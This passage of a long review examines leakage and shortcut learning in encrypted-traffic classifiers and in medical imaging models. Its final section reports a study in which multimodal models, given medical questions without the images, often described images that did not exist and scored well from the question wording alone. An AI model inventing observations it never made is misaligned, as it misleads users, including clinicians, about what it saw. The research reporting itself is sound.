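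Some newer work has adopted the stricter practice. *NetCoFi* (2026) divides the data by flow even when the model classifies single packets. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) includes leakage-resistant design among the basic steps of building a classifier.

### Flows from the same machine

A per-flow split keeps the packets of a flow together, but two flows from the same machine can still be divided between the training and test sets. If one laptop in a laboratory produced most of the Skype traffic, a model can learn to recognise the laptop rather than Skype. The IP address would identify the laptop directly. Less obvious clues include the TCP window size and the time to live, which both depend partly on the operating system.

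Liu and colleagues measured how much addresses and ports improve classification under a per-flow split. On whole flows from CSTNET-TLS1.3, ET-BERT's macro F1 was 60.0% without them and 85.2% with them, while YaTC's rose from 74.4% to 92.9%. This gain would last only where websites keep the same addresses.

Yu and colleagues varied the proportion of source addresses that appeared in both training and test data from none to all, while keeping the rest of the evaluation the same. Full overlap raised the accuracy of a simple linear classifier by 33 points and that of ET-BERT by 32. When they masked the hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports, the gain shrank to about 8 points. The remaining gain suggests that a model can still recognise some machines by other means.

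They then tested three classifiers with a host-disjoint split, which puts all the flows that one machine started in the same set, training or test. The table compares the macro F1 scores with those from a random split of whole flows.

| Model | ISCX-VPN, random flows | ISCX-VPN, host-disjoint | USTC-TFC, random flows | USTC-TFC, host-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.2% | 18.9% | 97.8% | 74.1% |
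| YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% | 98.7% | 75.4% |

On ISCX-VPN, YaTC lost 55 points even though no flow had been split between training and test data. For models that classify whole flows, having the same machines in both sets may therefore be a bigger problem than having packets from the same flow in both.

### Whether a host-disjoint split is too strict

These losses may overstate how much a model relied on leakage. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) note in *When Simple Model Just Works* that members of a laboratory generated the traffic in ISCX-VPN. Each application's traffic may therefore come from only a few machines. If two laptops produced all the Skype traffic, a host-disjoint split leaves at most one for training. The model may then fail on the other because it could not learn how Skype traffic varies between machines. A model trained on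 a hundred laptops might still recognise Skype on a new one.

Yu and colleagues scored all three models on the same set of classes in each run, which makes the comparison between models fair but does not make up for a lack of variety in the training data. That lack may have limited the scores on USTC-TFC, where a linear classifier and two much more elaborate models all scored between 74% and 76%. Such similar scores would be expected if the split had left some test data that no model could learn to classify from the training data. But the models could also have relied on the same clues about the machines, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

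In another re-test, *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) used 75 recordings of traffic on a commercial 5G network, each containing a single application. Their neural network had a macro F1 of 99.2% when they split flows at random and 56.7% when they put all flows from a recording in the same set, either training or test. Knowing only which recording a flow came from was enough for 98.3% under the random split, so the higher score was worthless as evidence. The lower score is hard to interpret because several of the 15 applications had only one or two recordings. In one division, all the traffic from the game Roblox landed in the test set, and the model had to assign it to the "metaverse" category after training on only one other application of that kind, Zepeto.

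Some real signal remained in the stricter split, however. Decision trees that used 13 summary statistics for each flow, such as its volume, still scored 84.9% on it. The neural network's fall to 56.7% therefore exaggerates how much information was lost.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the test on a month of traffic from a national research network, which included 48,072 client addresses. Macro F1 was nearly the same with a client-disjoint split (77.9%) as with a random split of flows (78.1%), but it fell to 58.8% with a server-disjoint split. This suggests that the collapse on ISCX-VPN has much to do with how its creators recorded it, and that a classifier trained on many client machines does not necessarily fail on new ones. However, two datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and Sharma and colleagues did not test ET-BERT, YaTC or NetMamba.

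They propose choosing the split by experiment. Before training the real model, researchers would fit a decision tree to each identifier separately, such as the server address, and adopt the split under which no tree does better than always guessing the most common class. This can be hard to achieve, even on their own data. For the 5G dataset, they chose to put each recording entirely in either the training or the test data, but the server address alone still scored 76.5%, more than their neural network. It is also unclear whether the split should always make the address useless for prediction, since a real classifier will process traffic from many of the same servers again.

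*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counts dependence between training and test examples as leakage unless the claim concerns a setting with the same dependence. A company that trains a classifier on its employees' laptops and then monitors the same laptops can fairly test it with flows from those laptops in both the training and test sets. If it sells the classifier to other companies, it needs a host-disjoint test, in which no laptop contributes flows to both sets.

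Repeated traffic can also cause leakage, even when no flow is split, because identical sequences of packet lengths and directions often occur in both training and test data. Jerabek and colleagues examined 12 datasets and found that keeping only one copy of each sequence would shrink half of them by more than half. Some of this repetition is natural, because applications keep sending the same kinds of request, and a classifier in real use would also benefit from it. Removing every duplicate could therefore make the test harder than the task itself, but keeping them all rewards memorisation, so the score gives little indication of how the model would handle traffic that was not in its training data.

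Strict splits also make test results less stable. Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, studied connections between infected machines and their controllers. They had 17,577 flows from 62 recordings of real incidents, and kept each recording on one side of the split because its flows shared servers and other characteristics. The flows contained only 2,132 unique combinations of source, destination, port and recording. Malicious examples made up 55.1% of the flows but 4.2% of the combinations. They divided the recordings into five parts for testing, because ten would have left some malware families out of some test sets. With so few recordings, one model's F1 score ranged from 0.60 to 0.97 across the five parts. A single Emotet recording was largely responsible for the lowest score.

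### The same error in other sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan's criterion is part of their 2023 survey of leakage across the sciences. They collected 22 reviews in which researchers had found errors in the use of machine learning in their own fields. Leakage appeared in every review, affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, now has 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. The list was last updated in May 2024, before the re-tests of ET-BERT and its successors. It includes an entry for computer networks, with four papers whose training and test data were not independent, and one for computer security, where a review had found pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers.

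The total does not measure how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan call their original count a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same mistake and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The total also does not show that 648 conclusions are false, because a leak can be small and a claim may still hold in narrower circumstances than its authors stated.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, and several have close parallels in traffic classification. In a histopathology study they cite, researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images from the same patients in both training and test data. A per-packet split similarly puts packets from the same flow in both sets. In protein research, related proteins can end up in both sets, much like different flows from one machine.

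Leakage can also occur after a correct split, when researchers process the training and test data together. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues deliberately made this mistake to measure its effect. One of their features was how often a TLS fingerprint occurs. Calculating it over the whole dataset instead of only the training data raised F1 by 0.28, about ten times any real difference between the methods they compared.

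Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper that claimed such an advantage had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better. Zhao and colleagues found something similar for single packets: simple classifiers with hand-picked header fields beat every pre-trained model under the per-flow split.

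## Which inputs the traffic classifiers depend on

When a stricter split lowers a classifier's accuracy, the drop shows that the classifier benefited from something its training and test data had in common, but not which bytes it used. Researchers can look for those bytes by building a simpler model that imitates the classifier, by changing part of the input at test time, or by also making that change in the training data and retraining the classifier. These tests measure different things, and some of the critics' conclusions are stronger than their tests support.

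### A VPN detector that could recognise the file format

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues gave an early warning in *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022). They examined the version of Wei Wang and colleagues' 1D-CNN (2017) that separates VPN traffic from other traffic in the ISCX-VPN dataset. Its published precision and recall were both at least 99.9%. The slides of a talk with the same title (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2023) list a reported F1 of 0.99 and a reproduced F1 of 0.959, but in the table of results, 0.959 is the precision and the reproduced F1 is 0.955.

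The neural network's input was the first 784 bytes of each capture file, where recording software stores packets. Each file begins with 40 bytes of metadata that were never sent over the network. An Ethernet header comes next in the non-VPN files, but about 90% of the VPN files go straight to the IP header. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore has a different meaning in most VPN files than in the others.

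Jacobs and colleagues used their tool Trustee, which trains a decision tree to imitate another model. It repeatedly collects the model's predictions on sample inputs, fits trees to them, and selects a tree that matches the model closely and changes little from run to run. For the VPN detector, a tree with only three conditions reproduced every decision on the test data.

The first condition was whether byte 49, counting from zero, was at most 17. In most VPN files, this byte is the IP protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In non-VPN files, it is the fourth byte of the sender's hardware address, which was above 17 for all but two of the recording machines. Conditions on bytes 43 and 47 classified the few exceptions.

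Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the network relied on these three bytes by changing them in the VPN test files to imitate random non-VPN files. A model that followed the tree would have misclassified every VPN file, but the network's scores did not change. The tree matched the network's answers on the original files, but the network had learned a different rule.

They then altered longer stretches of the test files. F1 fell to 0.856 when they changed bytes 32 to 63, to 0.734 for bytes 0 to 63, and to 0.398 for bytes 0 to 127. The network could instead use byte 23, which the slides identify as the link type, a code for the format of the recorded packets. It is 1 in files with Ethernet headers and 101 in files without them. On a live network, a monitoring device would record all traffic in the same format, so this byte would be useless for classification.

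A rule based only on file format would correctly label all the non-VPN files and about 90% of the VPN files, for an average recall of about 95%, close to the reproduced network's 95.6%. This suggests that the network used the format but does not prove it. The fall to 0.398 does not prove it either, because altering 128 bytes also destroys legitimate header information and produces files unlike any in the training data.

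### Retraining without addresses or payloads

Wickramasinghe and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training a new model for each change to the input. They ran 348 occlusion experiments on ET-BERT and YaTC, removing or randomising part of the input in both training and testing. They used ten websites from CSTNET-TLS1.3 and ten from CipherSpectrum, a dataset they recorded in 2024 by having automated browsers visit popular sites under the three main TLS 1.3 ciphers. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

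They also varied which bytes they used, for example single packets, the start of a flow, or several consecutive packets. The table gives average accuracy across these variations and both datasets. For the payload tests, they used only the variations that do not depend on the start of a connection, which is partly unencrypted.

| Input | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| All headers and payloads | 96% | 90% |
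| Hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports randomised | 51% | 62% |
| Encrypted payload only | 12% | 30% |
| Payload only, every byte set to the same value | 12% | 39% |
| Payload only, replaced with random bytes | 12% | 30% |

Randomising the addresses and ports had a large effect on average, but the results differed greatly between the datasets. With these fields randomised, ET-BERT's accuracy averaged 33% on CipherSpectrum and 70% on CSTNET-TLS1.3. Lin and colleagues designed ET-BERT to work without the IP header and ports, so its 45-point loss is weak evidence about the published model.

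Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested each model with its original input format, which is more relevant to the published claims. Accuracy fell from 91% to 59% for ET-BERT and from 93% to 68% for YaTC when the researchers randomised all the fields they considered likely to cause overfitting, including sequence numbers and timestamps. The published models therefore gained a lot from such fields, even without usable addresses.

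The experiments also show how easily one field can replace another. The table below shows accuracy on single packets from CSTNET-TLS1.3, with addresses and ports already randomized in every row.

| Further fields randomised | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Sequence and acknowledgment numbers, IP identification and IP checksum | 96% | 86% |
| TCP window size and options, including timestamps | 94% | 86% |
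| Both groups | 83% | 69% |

Removing the two groups separately lowered ET-BERT's score by one and three points, but removing both lowered it by 14. The model could mostly do without either group as long as it had the other, so an experiment that removed only one at a time would have made both look nearly irrelevant. The remaining 83% is not a measure of real signal, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues kept the original studies' splits, which are prone to leakage for single packets.

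YaTC did no better with real encrypted bytes than with random ones, so the content of the payload didn't help it. Its 30% accuracy came from payload length. Setting every byte to the same value raised accuracy to 39%, probably because the noise of the ciphertext had made the end of the payload harder to detect. When the researchers then cut the payload by a quarter and by half, accuracy fell to 35% and 31%.

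ET-BERT stayed close to chance in all these tests, so it could not use even the length. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute this to its input format, a string of tokens with no marked packet boundaries. YaTC instead gives each packet a fixed area in its grid, so a short payload leaves a visible gap.

This result is good evidence against the proposal by Lin and colleagues that ET-BERT detects imperfections in ciphers. If the ciphers are secure, the two models should find no pattern in the encrypted data, though their failure to find one in traffic from 20 websites doesn't prove that none exists. The result may not apply to older datasets, because much of their traffic is unencrypted and has a readable payload.

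### Why a fall at test time does not measure dependence

When Zhao and colleagues retrained ET-BERT without sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps, its accuracy under the per-packet split was still 52.2%. They also randomised these fields in the test packets without retraining the model, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%.

The fall to 19.5% shows that the original model relied heavily on these fields. It does not show that they contributed 78 points, because randomizing them can mislead the model as well as remove information. A random sequence number may fall in a range the model associates with another website, causing a wrong answer even when the rest of the packet would identify the right one. A retrained model learns to ignore the random fields and use whatever else is available.

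The loss of 45 points after retraining is therefore a better estimate of how much the fields added to the achievable score, but it can understate how much the original model relied on them. The retrained model's training and test data still contained packets from the same flows, so it may have relied on that leak instead.

Yu and colleagues compared setting IP addresses to zero with giving each flow new ones. The table gives macro F1 with the addresses set to zero. New addresses produced much the same pattern.

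| Model and dataset | Original addresses | Zero in testing only | Zero in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |
| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |

YaTC did just as well after training without addresses, so other parts of the input were enough for this task. The original model did respond to addresses, but the 11-point drop in the test-time results, taken alone, would have overstated how much YaTC's score depended on them.

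ET-BERT lost 47 points even after retraining. Yu and colleagues note that this could be due to lost information, a mismatch between the altered packets and those used in pre-training, or both. The contrast with YaTC and NetMamba may also have little to do with the models' designs, because ET-BERT had to recognise websites from single packets, while the other two had five packets from each flow and an easier dataset. As in the occlusion experiments, ET-BERT's input also included addresses that its published version omits.

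Rankings of important features have a similar weakness. They can identify predictive fields, but they don't show whether a classifier could do without them. Yu and colleagues ranked 22 header fields with four methods, three times each. On CSTNET-TLS1.3, the destination address was in the top five in two-thirds of the rankings, but a classifier retrained without it did no worse. The source address was in the top five in 92% of the rankings, and removing it lowered performance by 22 points.

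The ranking of features by importance also changes with the inputs available. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise the 120 websites under a per-packet split. Parts of the IP addresses were its most important features, and its accuracy was 98.9%. After they removed the addresses, the sequence and acknowledgment numbers became the most important features, and accuracy was still 92.6%.

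### What pre-training contributed

Lin and colleagues credited ET-BERT's success mainly to pre-training. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the pre-trained weights with random values and trained the model on the labelled packets. It reached 97.1%, compared with 97.4% for the pre-trained version. The high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that ET-BERT learned anything useful from unlabelled traffic.

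Zhao and colleagues conclude that ET-BERT's pre-training is "mostly useless", but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. They used only a per-packet split with plenty of labelled data, which makes it easy for a model to learn to match packets from the same flow. Pre-training might matter more when labels are scarce. It raised F1 considerably in the smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues, although some of that gain may have come from helping the model learn the same shortcut from fewer examples. Neither experiment tests whether pre-training helps when all packets from a flow are kept on the same side of the train/test split.

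Tests with frozen encoders are more direct evidence of what the models learned in pre-training. The table shows accuracy on the 120 websites under a per-flow split.

| Model with frozen encoder | Single packets | Whole flows |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| YaTC | 15.5% | 34.0% |
| NetMamba | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| TrafficFormer | 29.7% | 46.3% |
| netFound | 1.9% | 28.0% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 71.0% | 71.3% |

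With its encoder frozen, ET-BERT reached only 17.5% accuracy, even on a per-packet split. Its embeddings did not contain the shortcut in a form that a small classifier could use, so the full model must have learned it mainly from the labelled packets. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the five nearest neighbours of each packet's embedding came from the same website. Before training on labels, 71% of packets had no neighbour from the same website, and after training, all five neighbours were from the same website for 97% of packets.

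These results undermine the idea that the older models' pre-training produces general-purpose summaries of traffic. They do not show that the models are poor classifiers, because an encoder can be a good starting point for further training even if its embeddings are not much use without it. When Zhao and colleagues trained the whole netFound model, its accuracy on whole flows rose from 28.0% to 90.8%, although they did not test how much pre-training contributed. Its 1.9% accuracy on single packets is a poor measure of its ability, since they had to fill its input with 72 copies of the same packet.

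Pre-training did help Pcap-Encoder. Zhao and colleagues started from T5, a general language model, and trained it first to reconstruct packets and then to answer questions about their headers. With the encoder frozen, the original T5 recognised the website 8.5% of the time, and the version trained in both stages did so 71.0% of the time. These results don't show what Pcap-Encoder's embeddings contain that other models' embeddings lack.

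### How far the critics' own models rely on addresses

Several of the questions used to train Pcap-Encoder are about field values, including the source and destination IP addresses. When Zhao and colleagues removed the addresses from the labelled training data and the test data, macro F1 for classifying the websites fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. Removing the payload instead lowered it only to 63.6%.

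Scores also fell sharply for the simple classifiers that outperformed Pcap-Encoder. Zhao and colleagues gave these classifiers hand-picked header fields, including addresses, ports and sequence numbers. LightGBM did best on both tasks. It builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives macro F1 on single packets under a per-flow split.

| Model | Websites, with addresses | Websites, without | Applications, with addresses | Applications, without |
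|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 82.4% | 40.6% | 82.6% | 74.5% |
| Random forest | 78.0% | 39.4% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| Pcap-Encoder, frozen | 63.7% | 13.0% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

These losses affect the comparison with earlier models, which could not use the addresses. With a frozen encoder, TrafficFormer reached a macro F1 of 24.0% on the websites and 54.4% on the applications, both higher than Pcap-Encoder's scores without addresses. Pcap-Encoder's lead on these two tasks therefore seems to come largely from using the addresses, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as the only model with a useful representation.

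However, the removal test may overstate how much Pcap-Encoder depends on addresses. Its encoder was pre-trained on packets with addresses and stayed frozen while the small classifier was trained on packets without them. Part of the performance loss could therefore come from unfamiliar inputs, an uncertainty that Yu and colleagues also raise about ET-BERT. A fairer test would repeat the pre-training without addresses.

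LightGBM has no pre-training to interfere, so its drop in performance is easier to interpret. Without addresses, it still did slightly better than every fully trained model from the earlier papers. On the websites, however, its lead over the best of them, TrafficFormer, shrank from 43 points to less than two. On the applications, it stayed ahead of the best, ET-BERT, by about five points. LightGBM also kept the port numbers, which these models lacked, so its remaining lead doesn't prove that it is a better method.

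The case for simple classifiers is stronger on speed. All the pre-trained models were slower than the random forest, taking up to 2,048 times as long to classify traffic. The extra computation did not make them more accurate on single packets. Zhao and colleagues did not report results for simple classifiers on whole flows, so it is unclear whether one could match netFound's 90.8%.

Wang and colleagues, who also developed NetMamba, take a case-by-case view of using addresses. This is a reasonable defence of using them on a network where they are stable, and it would apply to Pcap-Encoder as much as to NetMamba. It does not justify comparing a model that has addresses with one that lacks them and attributing the difference in performance to the quality of their representations.

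### Tests in a simulated new network

Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, tried to identify harmful inputs automatically. Their method requires a large training set and a smaller labelled verification set from the setting where the classifier will run. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and find its five most important features.
2. Remove each of the five in turn, retrain, and measure accuracy on the verification set.
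3. Permanently discard the feature whose removal gives the best result.
4. Repeat with the remaining features, then keep the version that did best on the verification set.

They measured the final result on a third set, which they had not used to choose features. They kept each flow within a single set, and the verification and third sets came from later recordings than the training set. Because they had no recordings from a different network, they simulated one by replacing the IP addresses and shifting the TCP timestamps in the later data.

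The table gives macro F1 for a random forest. The first three result columns are for the classifier with all its features, and the last is for the version that ShortcutCatcher selected. The two application datasets contain traffic from phone apps, recorded a month apart or from different app versions.

| Dataset | Original recordings | Later recordings | Later, with simulated network | Simulated network, after feature removal |
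|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN services | 53.9% | 22.7% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
| Apps, a month apart | 66.5% | 54.7% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Apps, different versions | 70.5% | 58.7% | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| 120 websites | 61.4% | 59.4% | 9.5% | 20.5% |

Real changes over time had a moderate effect on three of the four datasets. The classifier lost about 12 points on each app dataset and only two on the websites. Its performance on these datasets collapsed under the simulated change of network. On the websites, it lost another 50 points, which fits its heavy reliance on addresses in the earlier experiments.

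The VPN services are the exception, because accuracy on them fell sharply even without altered addresses. When Zhao and colleagues split the original VPN recordings at random instead of by time, the classifier reached 88.0% on those recordings but 11.0% on later ones, no better than guessing among six services. Removing features raised accuracy on the later recordings to 43.7%. These numbers are imprecise because the training set had 840 flows and the final set 240, but the small sample cannot explain such a large difference.

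The simulated network is a harsh test because it gives every server a new address, whereas many real services would keep theirs. The addresses also change only in the test data, so the new values may mislead the classifier rather than just deprive it of information. The results after feature removal better indicate what it can achieve without stable addresses, because those classifiers were retrained. Their scores are higher, between 20.5% and 36.4%, but still far below the published ones.

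Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is partly circular, because they altered fields they already suspected and then found that removing those fields helped. Their one unexpected discovery was that, in the app datasets, every packet in a flow had the same TCP checksum, a value used to detect transmission errors. Members of the ET-BERT team had created these datasets to test how well classifiers generalise.

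This happened because the recording devices left calculating the checksum to their network hardware, and the software saved each packet before the hardware had filled in the correct value. The unfinished checksum therefore identified the flow and, because the apps had been recorded one after another, also helped to identify the app. ShortcutCatcher exposed the problem only because the researchers recalculated the checksums after changing the addresses. Otherwise, the verification set would have contained the same artefact, which would have looked like a useful feature.

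Because the method removes one feature at a time, it can also miss interchangeable shortcuts, like the two groups of header fields in the occlusion experiments. But some of the features it kept make sense. For the apps recorded a month apart, it kept the length of the fourth packet in a flow, which depends on how an app communicates. The classifier's final macro F1 of 26.5% is low for practical use but well above the roughly 4% expected from guessing among 27 apps.

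## Shortcuts in medical imaging compared with those in traffic

ShortcutCatcher addresses misleading features already present in a dataset. Medical imaging researchers have studied how such features get there for longer than traffic researchers have. They also often have images from other hospitals to test on, whereas Zhao and colleagues had to simulate a second network. The medical imaging experiments make it easier to tell which faults of traffic classifiers are common across machine learning and which are specific to encrypted data.

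### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient care network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). For the NIH and Mount Sinai, the researchers kept all of a patient's images in the same set, which is equivalent to a per-flow split in traffic classification.

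They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for a model trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
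| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did better on the combined test set than on either half. Most of the pneumonia cases in that set came from Mount Sinai and most of the other images from the NIH, so a model could often rank a pneumonia case above an image without pneumonia by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

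They then tested the explanation directly by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
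| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not help predict the disease, the model did equally well on internal data and on data from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the internal score rose and the gap between the two scores widened. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop on external data alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and held the rest constant.

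The shortcut clearly inflated the internal score, but it is less certain that it made the models worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each AUC in the last column has a margin of error of almost 0.1. The original model, trained on both hospitals at their natural rates, had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than models trained on either hospital alone (0.725 and 0.756), though these margins overlap too. A model that uses a shortcut can still have learned something useful.

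Collecting all the images at one hospital would not have solved the problem. A network classified portable radiographs from Mount Sinai as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images afterwards.

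### COVID-19 detectors trained on separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built datasets by taking positive images from one collection and negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive radiographs, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly.

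Models trained on this dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost about half of their performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the first one. Their poor performance was surprising because one research team had published both the positive and the negative Spanish images. But the two sets of images came from different repositories, and the negative images were all from a single hospital.

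DeGrave and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so an overly complex network was not the cause. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so mild cases that don't show on a radiograph were not the cause either.

To find out what the models used, they swapped laterality markers, the letters or tokens that label the patient's left or right side. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. A similar control would help with traffic, where changing header bytes at test time can mislead a model just because the altered packet is unfamiliar. Researchers could compare the effect of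 altering a suspect field with the effect of altering an equally long field that reveals nothing about the flow.

The models may also have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make negative radiographs look positive and vice versa. The network changed markers and image borders, but it also changed lung opacity, which is a real sign of COVID-19. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from the disease itself. This conclusion is partly an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared on external data but not how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts. They showed only that shortcuts could explain part of it.

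*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of how much disease signal a radiograph contains. It compares a model trained on COVIDx, a public dataset from an open-source project, with one trained on images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The Henry Ford positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months. The table gives the AUC of each model on its own test set and on three external collections.

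| Training data | Own test set | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with a perfect score on its own test set did far worse than the other model on every other test set. As with the per-packet split, the flawed test ranked the models in the wrong order.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its settings, were shortcuts. They took 46,894 normal radiographs, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because these images showed no disease, the networks could learn only the alteration. The networks still separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, with an AUC of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness, but stayed close to chance on the three external collections.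 Both shortcuts were therefore available in COVIDx, though other differences between its sources may also have contributed to the model's failure. Sharma and colleagues likewise tested for shortcuts in traffic data by training decision trees, each on a single identifier.

These faults were widespread. Reviewers who examined 62 papers from 2020 on COVID-19 imaging found no model of potential clinical use. In 48 of the papers, the researchers had tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. The reviewers also objected to small samples and poor documentation, so the models they rejected may not all have relied on shortcuts.

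Some of the errors came from reusing public data. *Machine Learning for COVID-19 Diagnosis and Prognostication* (Driggs, Selby and colleagues) describes datasets assembled from other public datasets and released under new names. Researchers then tested models on supposedly new data that included images the models had been trained on. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), many also used scans of children as examples of patients without COVID-19, so their models learned to recognise children. A later audit, *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* (Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues), found that only 43% of the datasets it examined reported patients' ages, and that some still contained children's X-rays without acknowledgement.

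### Device fingerprints in photoacoustic images

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) studied calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. All the images came from one hospital and two devices of the same model.

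The devices had broken or mistimed sensors and different patterns of noise. Bender and colleagues corrected for these faults, and the visible differences largely disappeared. A neural network could still identify the device perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, and it reached 0.98 on patches of only 3 by 3 millimetres. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

Bender and colleagues then varied the correlation between device and disease in the training data. A model trained at a correlation of 0.5 did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one in the same direction, but its performance fell steadily as the correlation weakened or reversed. Bias was already noticeable at 0.25. If half the subjects are ill and each device images half the subjects, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5% of the people on one device are ill and 37.5% on the other. Such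 an imbalance could easily arise by chance in a small study. When they balanced the training data, the model treated both devices alike, although its early layers still contained information about the device.

The two devices were different versions of the same model, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart. Bender and colleagues also warn that a single device can cause the same problem if researchers image healthy people first and patients later, because its sensors change over time. Recording one application after another creates the same problem in traffic, because the timestamps then differ between applications.

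### Medical benchmarks that models can pass without the images

More recent models answer written questions about medical images, which makes another shortcut possible, relying on the text of the question instead of the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without the images and without telling them that anything was missing. The models often described images that did not exist. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images, and results on medical benchmarks tended to be at the upper end of that range.

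These percentages include lucky guesses. On a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, GPT-5.1 was right 65.5% of the time with the images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Each question has five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model kept about 52% of its accuracy above that baseline, which is still a large share for questions that are supposed to require an image.

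Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers must therefore be predictable from the benchmark's wording and structure, so a high score on ReXVQA is not good evidence that a model can read X-rays. This does not prove that the other models ignored the X-rays, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that they did.

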